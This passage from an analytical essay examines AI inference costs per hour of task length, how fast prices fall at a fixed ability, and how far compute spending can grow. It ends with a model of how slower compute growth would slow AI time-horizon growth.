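The models' lowest hourly costs range from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs are much higher near the limit of what a model can do. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour where its curve flattens, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. GPT-5 costs $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so lengthening its horizon 2.7-fold takes about 25 times as much money per task.

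Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the cheapest points and the saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, though he later described the trend as weak and noisy. The chart covers few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line. Some curves jump at the end because the model did not submit its answer until the last moment.

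The prices of OpenAI's models are a more serious problem. METR seems to have estimated them from the cost of o1, an older model, and Ord suspects that the true prices are several times lower. If o3 cost a third as much, its $350 an hour would fall to $117, just below the human price. The apparent trend depends heavily on these models because they are the most expensive in the chart. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, although longer horizons still go with more tokens.

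Ord's method may also overstate what a typical success costs. METR's chart plots the spending limit per task, and a model can complete a task for much less. Suppose a model completes most two-hour tasks for $10 each, but needs a $100 limit to complete a few eight-hour tasks. Those extra successes help raise its estimated horizon to two hours. Dividing the limit by the horizon gives $50 an hour, but the two-hour tasks it completes cost $5 an hour.

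### When half the attempts fail

All these prices are for attempts, and at the 50% horizon half of them fail. DoiT, a company that sells cloud services, gives the usual correction:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

At a 50% success rate, each success therefore costs twice as much as an attempt. The table below applies this to Ord's figures.

| Model and task length | Hourly cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Human cost |
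|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $13 | $10 | $20 | $90 |
| GPT-5, 2 hours | $120 | $240 | $480 | $240 |
| o3, 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | $1,050 | $180 |

These are averages over many tasks. Repeated attempts at one particular task may never succeed, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. An employer would probably let the AI try once and give the failures to an engineer. If an attempt costs a, checking the result costs v, the success rate is p and the engineer costs h, this saves money when

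a + v < p × h

With a success rate of 50% and an engineer at $120 an hour, the attempt and the check together must cost less than $60 per hour of human work to save money. GPT-5 easily meets this limit on 45-minute tasks but not on two-hour ones. If an engineer spends ten minutes checking each hour's worth of work, o3 only breaks even at its cheapest point, because the check adds $20 to the $40 attempt. OpenAI also counts employees' time as part of what a successful task costs a business.

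Spending more per attempt can lower the cost per success. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested a coding agent on five software tasks at several levels of thinking effort. On four of them, the agent nearly always succeeded at any level, so extra thinking mostly added cost. But when it received only the raw bug report for one of these four, it succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. High effort was therefore cheaper per success if each attempt cost less than 2.1 times as much as at low effort. Better instructions also helped. Across ten descriptions of the same task that were more structured than the bug report, the agent succeeded 99.6% of the time overall.

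### Longer tasks or more spending per hour?

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why inference costs per task may rise. A model may take on tasks that would also have taken a person longer, or it may use more compute for each hour of human work it replaces. Only the second brings AI closer to being more expensive than people.

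Suppose a model does one-hour tasks for $4 each, and its successor does eight-hour tasks for $32. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but the hourly cost is still $4, or 3% of an engineer's. If the successor needs $320 per task instead, the hourly cost has risen tenfold, to $40. Improvements that raise the hourly cost tenfold can't continue for long, because three more would bring it to $40,000.

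Redwood Research expects an AI model's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, and then faster as the model nears its limit. Better models would stay in the proportional range up to longer tasks. In some fields where answers are easy to check, Redwood thinks that doubling the task length beyond that range might take eight times as much compute. The cost per hour of task length would then quadruple with each doubling, so a model that starts at $4 an hour would reach $256 an hour after three doublings.

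The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 came from handling longer tasks at a similar hourly cost. It names one likely exception, the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly by spending much more on compute relative to the cost of human labor. Its graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they are not evidence for this view. A reader suggested testing it by checking whether the cost per task doubles faster than the time horizon.

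Fixed benchmarks provide a different test because their questions don't get longer, so longer tasks can't explain a yearly rise in the cost of record results. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year.

Spending per task rose from a low level. Among models that offered the best score for their price when they came out, the median cost of running GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was $0.08. Running SWE-bench Verified, a set of about 500 software problems, now costs thousands of dollars with some models, or several dollars per problem. The extreme case is a high-compute version of o3, which cost about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI puzzles. So models have been using more compute for the same work, though on many tests they remain far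 cheaper than skilled people.

### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues also measured how the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score changed over time. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by its token prices at the time, taken from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated the price trend among models with the same score, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

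The last column below shows how much of the yearly gain in scores, measured in log-odds, disappears when their equation holds cost constant.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval | Share of gains linked to higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 48% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5 to 26 | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 19% |

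The price of matching an old record can fall while the cost of setting a new one rises. Suppose matching last year's record now costs a fifth of what it did originally, and this year's record costs three times that original amount. The new record then costs a buyer 15 times as much as the old one. At the top of both ranges, with a tenfold fall and an 18-fold rise, it costs 180 times as much. At such prices, many buyers will settle for last year's ability.

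The link with higher costs is weak on SWE-bench, the benchmark most relevant to software engineers, but there is little data. *The Price of Progress* has only 13 data points for its main SWE-bench estimate, and the interval includes both a small rise in price and a steep fall. The 48% for science questions is also less certain than it looks, because holding cost constant made no difference to the yearly gain among the seven record-setting models alone. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of time when both rise together.

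On GPQA-Diamond, the price of achieving the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. New and expensive abilities may therefore become cheap faster than the average suggests. Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to better software. To estimate this, they removed the effect of cheaper hardware and used models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep the prices of those models close to costs.

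Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses similar evidence against Ord. He analysed only models that were among the best available at release, so his analysis leaves out how much cheaper the same ability became later. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million that December. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

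Developers lower the price of a task by distilling large models into smaller ones, teaching models to reason in fewer words, and running them on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the price falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year overall. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI says the fall might slow because models below some size may be unable to do complex work however well developers train them, and because distilled models often do better on benchmarks than in real use.

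A more recent estimate is higher. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of reaching a given level of performance had been falling 13-fold a year since 2023. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach that level, across different models and amounts of reasoning.

### What Zhu's index establishes

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in prices, but its index covers the whole market for text and code instead of following the cheapest model. The index adjusts list prices per token for each model's ability, estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other reasonable ways to measure ability give central estimates between 29% and 59%.

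The whole fall came from better models entering the market at prices similar to those of older ones. New models in February and September 2025 account for half of the fall, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

A price per token says little about the cost of a task, since a newer model may use many more tokens. Zhu therefore also multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The three resulting estimates disagree even about the direction of change:

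| Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise | 46% fall to 4.3-fold rise |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | 2.2-fold rise | 15% fall to 5.8-fold rise |
| March to July 2026 | 38% fall | 77% fall to 86% rise |

The cause is mainly a lack of data on token use. The firm Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. An earlier version of the study reported that the price per task had stopped falling, but Zhu has withdrawn that result. The index also can't be used to refute Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because it covers only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate. Still, the slow fall in the price per token suggests that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score may fall much faster than the prices most buyers pay.

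### Does reinforcement learning make longer answers necessary?

Ord has a further reason to expect high inference costs. He argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that growth in pre-training stalled and that developers turned to reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason at length. If most of the benefit comes from the longer reasoning, users have to pay for it on every task.

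In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Such increases were possible only from a low base, and he expects them to become impractical soon. Longer reasoning would then be the main source of gains from this approach.

The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its scores on a mathematics test. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase added 30 points for inference and 16.5 for reinforcement learning. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord's figure of 10,000 follows from rounding 16.5 points to half of 30.

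Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but it doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of training costs. In a study Epoch AI cites, a newer training method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

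Small changes in the slope greatly change how much compute is needed. If better methods doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, to 33 points, the 60-point improvement would take only about 66 times as much compute instead of 4,300. Ord's comparison fits the first reasoning models reasonably well, but it provides little evidence about how efficiently developers train models in late 2026.

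### What the models of 2026 cost

Public data on more recent models mostly give prices per token or per benchmark task, so they don't show whether hourly costs have risen since Ord's analysis. DoiT, citing Artificial Analysis, puts the average cost per task in that firm's tests at $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. At $120 an hour, $2.75 buys 83 seconds of an engineer's time. Even if half the attempts failed, these models would be cheaper than an engineer on any task that takes a person more than about three minutes, excluding the cost of checking. However, the tests are much shorter than the week-long tasks at the limit of what AI can do, where Ord expects costs to be highest.

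Company budgets suggest that heavy use is still affordable. Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months after 5,000 engineers took up a coding agent at $500 to $2,000 each a month, according to IMD (2026). But an engineer at $120 an hour costs about $20,000 a month, so the agent added 2.5% to 10% to that cost. It would pay for itself if it saved each engineer four to 17 hours a month.

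Token prices fell sharply in the second half of the year. On 1 September, a price index from the data firm Silicon Data dropped below $1 per million tokens for the first time, less than half its summer peak. Forkast links the fall to price cuts by three leading developers within 72 hours. Anthropic, for example, cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% in Claude Fable 5.1. It estimated that this would save customers 25% on typical work and up to 45% on work by agents.

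Some of the decline comes from buyers choosing weaker models. American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. Fortune (2026) reported that the most advanced models' share of use also fell, from 53% in early August to 45%. This shift is what one would expect if the best models cost more than most tasks justify.

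Lower prices have not reduced total spending. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, even though token prices had fallen more than 90% since 2023. Companies ran more agents and automated more of their work. Use can grow like this whether the hourly cost is falling, stable or rising.

### How long cost could delay the use of AI

The delay depends on how expensive a new ability is at first and how quickly its price falls. The table below shows how long the price would take to fall to $60 an hour, the break-even point at a 50% success rate. The slowest rate of decline matches both Zhu's index and the lowest range of science scores in *The Price of Progress*.

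| Hourly cost at first demonstration | Price falls 10-fold a year | Price falls 5-fold a year | Price falls 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 4 months | 5 months | 16 months |
| $350 | 9 months | 13 months | 40 months |
| $1,200 | 16 months | 22 months | 68 months |

Employers might accept a higher price when AI is faster than a person or when no engineer is available. A reader in the discussion with Tremlett and Ord questions the assumption that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. If long projects are worth more per hour than short ones, buyers could afford a rising hourly cost. Having to check the AI's work carefully would reduce what they could afford to pay for it, and a shortage of chips to run models could delay use even at an acceptable price.

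If the hourly cost of new records stays constant, a forecast of affordable AI has the same doubling time as METR's trend but arrives later. If that cost keeps rising, the delay between AI first completing a task and doing so affordably grows. For example, if each year's records cost three times as much per hour as the last, and prices then fall tenfold a year, each year of progress adds 5.7 months to the wait for affordability (12 × ln 3 / ln 10). The length of task AI can complete affordably then doubles every 5.3 months, while the record doubles every 3.6. If we start from the record of 16 hours in May 2026 and assume that tasks of this length were just affordable then, AI would first complete a working month's task in spring 2027 and do so affordably in late 2027.

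The first demonstration is less sensitive to cost because it needs only a limited number of runs. At o3's $350 an hour, one attempt at a 167-hour task would cost about $58,000, and METR's usual six attempts would cost $350,000. A large developer could pay that for a few tasks. Reinforcement learning on tasks of this length would be much harder to afford, since 10,000 attempts would cost $585 million at the same price. Gundlach and colleagues similarly expect benchmark costs to move with the cost of reinforcement learning, and to slow research if they rise. A high hourly cost could therefore delay new abilities too, if models have to practise long tasks many times before they can do them.

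## How long can spending on compute keep growing?

Spending on compute cannot keep tripling every year until 2030. If OpenAI's compute bill tripled each year from $50 billion in 2026, it would pass 1% of US economic output in 2028 and 10% in 2030. The company's plans imply much slower growth, of about 1.65-fold a year. Shortages of finance, power or memory chips could slow spending sooner, and rising AI revenue could keep it growing for longer.

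### Earlier warnings

OpenAI researchers pointed out in *AI and Compute* (2018) how fast the compute used to train the largest AI models was growing. In 2022, CSET argued that this growth "cannot be sustained for long". One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012, equivalent to 5.3-fold growth a year. CSET expected a slowdown because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large training runs congested the connections between processors.

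Growth slowed only slightly. Training compute still rose 4.3-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025. Anyone who took the warning to mean twofold annual growth from early 2022 would have underestimated the compute used in the largest training run of mid-2025 by a factor of about 15.

A later CSET report again found signs of slowing and emphasized diminishing returns. Increasing a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share of its programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%, and spending a trillion dollars would raise it only to 90%. But record pass rates had already exceeded those figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

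CSET had sensible reasons to expect a slowdown, but investors proved willing to pay far more than before. ChatGPT came out late in 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled the next year, according to Epoch AI. Even short-range forecasts have been too low. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July. To make a useful prediction of when growth will stop, forecasters therefore have to identify a level of spending that nobody could afford.

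### What companies plan to spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta build many of the data centres that AI developers use. Their capital spending, which goes mostly to chips and buildings, exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total of their forecasts for the whole year at between $720 billion and $740 billion.

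Spending will probably rise again in 2027, but more slowly. Alphabet's finance chief expects a significant increase, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies. That would be 1.6 times the 2026 figure, or less if the bank counts more than these four companies. With price-performance improving 30% a year, the compute they buy would grow about 2.1-fold.

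The developers' own figures are less reliable. Anthropic's prospectus contains its first audited accounts, as Futurum Group expected in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, but only the full-year accounts in a US prospectus are normally audited. OpenAI's figures come from an investor presentation and unnamed people who spoke to the press.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
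| OpenAI, compute spending to 2030 | $856 billion | Company plan from July 2026 |
| OpenAI, revenue in 2026 | about $35 billion | Reported forecast, unaudited |
| OpenAI, revenue in 2027 | $105 billion | Reported forecast, unaudited |
| OpenAI, cash burn in 2026 and 2027 | $45 billion and $40 billion | Reported forecast, unaudited |
| Anthropic, revenue in first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | Prospectus, interim figure |
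| Anthropic, commitments for compute and related items | $441 billion to $807 billion | Press counts based on company filings |

In February OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending, and by July its plan had risen to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Even the larger sum implies that spending growth will slow. If it covers 2026 to 2030 and starts with the $50 billion that OpenAI's president gave for 2026, spending grows about 1.65-fold a year. Tripling spending every year would bring the total for the same period to about $6 trillion, seven times the plan.

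The forecasts for 2027, which CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports from The Information, also imply slower growth. A company's total spending is roughly its revenue plus its cash burn, so OpenAI would spend about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. If compute keeps the same share of the total, spending on it would grow 1.8-fold, from $50 billion to $91 billion. OpenAI may raise its plans again.

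Counts of Anthropic's compute commitments differ because some contracts are conditional. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $441 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gives $518 billion for compute that Anthropic largely cannot cancel. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a New York Times count of up to $807 billion over the next decade. Spread evenly, the highest figure is about $81 billion a year, twice the annual rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. These contracts therefore secure about one more doubling of spending, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the company to need more.

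### When would spending reach 10% of US output?

Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry's capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US output. At that ratio, 1% of US output is about $333 billion and 10% is about $3.3 trillion. The table below shows how many years from 2026 spending would take to reach each level. Its two starting points overlap because OpenAI rents much of its compute from the large cloud companies.

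| Spending in 2026 | Yearly growth | Years to 1% | Years to 3% | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, $50 billion | 3-fold | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI's compute, $50 billion | 2-fold | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| OpenAI's compute, $50 billion | 1.65-fold | 3.8 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Four companies' capital spending, $730 billion | 3-fold | already past | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Four companies' capital spending, $730 billion | 1.7-fold | already past | 0.6 | 2.9 |

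Ordinary economic growth hardly changes these dates. If US output grows 5% a year in dollar terms, OpenAI takes about two months longer to reach 10% of it at threefold annual growth. Measuring against world output instead, which is about three times as large, adds one year.

One percent is high for a single company but not absurd, since Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, or 0.7%. At 3%, OpenAI would spend as much as the whole industry does now, and at 10% it would spend more than three times as much. Spending could therefore keep tripling into 2028 if investors remain willing to fund it, but that pace would be very hard to sustain through 2029.

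The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute can't keep rising for long. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share starts at 20%, rises by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold yearly growth in their compute would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks such spending growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

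### Finance

The large cloud companies used to pay for data centres mostly with cash from their own businesses. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's calculation that capital spending at five of them was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026.

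That forecast was about right. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that capital spending that quarter exceeded cash flow by $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left after capital spending, so the four together were about $26 billion short. If spending and cash flow kept their growth rates after crossing, spending would exceed cash flow by 38% after one year and 91% after two.

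So far, investors have covered the gap. LaC News24 reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Meta also wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX has agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

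Developers without such large businesses can borrow with the help of their suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will use. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Most of the debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest, while the debt it doesn't back pays 8.5%.

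Lenders provided another $15.2 billion for data centres, with Google guaranteeing the rent. Anthropic had announced this building programme when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but the guarantees don't remove the risk. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom and Google could lose sales and have to cover a customer's debts at the same time.

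Stock-market listings raise a lot of money, but only once. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in June, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from its listing in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That would pay for about two years of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of about $40 billion a year. If the bill tripled to $120 billion a year, the money would last eight months. A listed company can sell more shares later, but the price depends on how investors judge its results each quarter.

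Investors still pay for AI growth, but they have become harder to please and increasingly distinguish between companies. In late October, Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day after it reported weak advertising sales and kept its spending plans, according to *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026). OpenAI, which has put off its listing until 2027, now seeks $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its earlier target was at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose 34% on their first day of trading.

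### Power and memory chips

A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If this tripled every year, it would have 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and 51 a year later. Building the last 34 gigawatts would cost about $1.3 trillion, most of which cloud companies and their lenders would have to pay in advance.

Companies with enough money may still not get power on time. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, a little slower than before.

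Memory is a less obvious limit. To write each token, the chips running a model must read its weights (the numbers it learned in training) from fast memory. For Kimi K2.6, a large open model, that means reading 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), although each read can serve many users.

Memory now makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. If memory prices rose by half and chipmakers raised their own prices in proportion to costs, chips would become about 32% more expensive. That would cancel roughly a year's improvement in compute per dollar.

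### Longer projects

Compute growth could slow even if money remained plentiful, because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the product.

| Main task | Developer's compute investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
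| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Growth in spending on compute could slow even if investors still have money, because they may wait to see what each tenfold expansion earns before they pay for the next. If successive expansions take one, two and three years, yearly growth falls from tenfold to 3.2-fold and then to 2.2-fold. With such delays, Epoch AI expects a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2035 instead of 2030.

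The size of the effect is uncertain. The same essay elsewhere estimates the added delay at eight months per tenfold increase, or possibly four. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Investors in 2026 have also waited less than the argument assumes. Anthropic's lenders committed money before the data centres existed, and OpenAI's spending has grown faster than the 2.2-fold a year used in Epoch AI's projection. But chip factories and power plants still take years to build, so early commitments can shorten the wait between projects without making each project much faster.

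### Can revenue pay for the next expansion?

The best argument for continued growth is that revenue from better models pays for more compute. Anthropic is the strongest example. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 1,368% on a year earlier, while compute costs rose 300%. Compute costs were 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, down from 201%. The company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter.

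Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Revenue rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second, but only 1.5-fold from the second to the third. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. Spending on compute also rose slightly as a share of revenue, to about 58%. Still, 1.5-fold growth a quarter is nearly fivefold a year, enough to keep up with compute spending that grows fourfold a year. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

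OpenAI is further from funding itself through revenue. Its expected revenue for 2026 is about 70% of its compute spending, and The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that its cash burn is roughly 80% above an earlier figure. If revenue triples in 2027, as OpenAI forecasts, it could cover compute spending as long as that spending no more than roughly doubles.

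Demand may be strong enough to support such growth. Epoch AI roughly estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. That shortfall would let developers sell nearly everything their chips can produce. But The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates around the start of December. Token counts also include uses, such as search summaries, that bring in little money.

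Developers would soon need far more revenue to keep increasing their spending on compute. If compute continues to take 55% of revenue, a developer that spends 1% of US output on compute needs about $600 billion in revenue a year, and one that spends 10% needs about $6 trillion, or 18% of US output. Customers would pay that much only if AI did a large share of the work that people now do for wages. The forecast that AI will outperform white-collar workers therefore partly supports itself, because revenue from such AI could fund the compute needed to improve it further. But the revenue has to arrive early enough to fund each increase in compute. If models became more capable without bringing in much more revenue, perhaps because companies were slow to adopt them, investors would have to cover a growing shortfall or spending would slow.

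### Pauses by choice

Developers could also slow down even if they have the money and chips to continue. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow AI development so safety research could catch up, and at Anthropic's listing he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has already delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow development on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators.

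A pause in training would not necessarily slow the growth of compute. Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the capacity it has ordered, and could use it to serve customers or study safety. If Anthropic's compute grew fourfold a year, it would double during a six-month pause, so the company could make up some of the lost time with larger training runs and more experiments. A pause would have a more lasting effect if governments or developers limited the size of training runs afterwards, or if investors responded by funding fewer data centres.

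## How far would AI progress slow if compute growth slowed?

Halving the growth rate of compute would probably slow the growth of AI time horizons by somewhat less than half. The most detailed forecast of a slowdown, by Whitfill and colleagues in November 2025, puts the effect at exactly half because its main model assumes that only compute limits how fast researchers find better methods. Time horizons have since grown faster than research compute can easily explain, so something else probably drives part of the progress.

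### From compute growth to time horizon growth

The model's four quantities are the time horizon Y, training compute C, experimental compute E and software efficiency A. The growth rates below are logarithmic, so 3.3-fold growth a year is written as ln 3.3, or 1.19.

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε percent, then

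growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

They also assume that researchers improve software by running experiments, and that new ideas get harder to find. As the earlier discussion of experiments showed, software growth then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Finally, they assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, so C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting gives

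growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The two growth rates are proportional as long as ε and λ/β stay constant. If ε is constant, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Because the time horizon and research compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε has been constant. They expect it to stay constant after 2025 but acknowledge that past data cannot guarantee this.

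For example, suppose research compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, compute grows 1.8-fold a year (the square root of 3.3). The horizon then doubles every 14 months, and going from 10 hours to 160 takes 56 months instead of 28.

Separate estimates of the constants roughly match the past trend. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, and Ho and Whitfill's work on OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. The constant of proportionality is therefore 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89. OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, which implies a constant of about 1. With a constant of 0.89, compute growth of 3.3-fold a year would double the horizon every 7.9 months, a little slower than the observed seven months. This is a good match for such rough inputs, but the estimate of ε is based on only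 two families of models.

The next table uses a constant of 1 and assumes that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year.

| Yearly growth in research spending | Yearly growth in research compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to a 16-fold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.9-fold | 6 months | 2.0 years |
| 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 9 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.65-fold | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 3.6 years |
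| none | 1.3-fold | 32 months | 10.6 years |

OpenAI's July 2026 plan implies that spending will grow about 1.65-fold a year. Epoch AI's argument about longer projects gives almost the same doubling time, because compute grows about 2.2-fold a year if each tenfold expansion takes three years.

### How soon the slowdown would be felt

Slower compute growth would take time to have its full effect. In this model, larger training runs account for about half of the horizon's growth, and that half slows as soon as compute growth does. Software progress slows later and gradually, because ideas keep getting harder to find and experiments no longer grow fast enough to compensate. The table below shows the effect of halving compute growth from 3.3-fold a year, with β set to 1.

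| Time since compute growth halved | Growth of the horizon, compared with before | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100% | 7.9 months |
| Immediately after | 74% | 10.6 months |
| 1 year | 60% | 13.2 months |
| 2 years | 55% | 14.4 months |
| Long run | 50% | 15.7 months |

If software progress didn't depend on compute at all, halving compute growth would reduce the horizon's growth only to 74% of its original rate. The dispute over how much researchers need experiments is therefore about whether the reduction would be a quarter or a half.

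Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition because they expect it to be fairly short. They also leave out the delay between buying chips and releasing the models trained on them, which would further postpone a slowdown in developers' products.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, larger versions of the same AI system should have longer time horizons. A plot of horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line, with the same slope for systems built with different methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested these predictions on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models from which they estimated ε.

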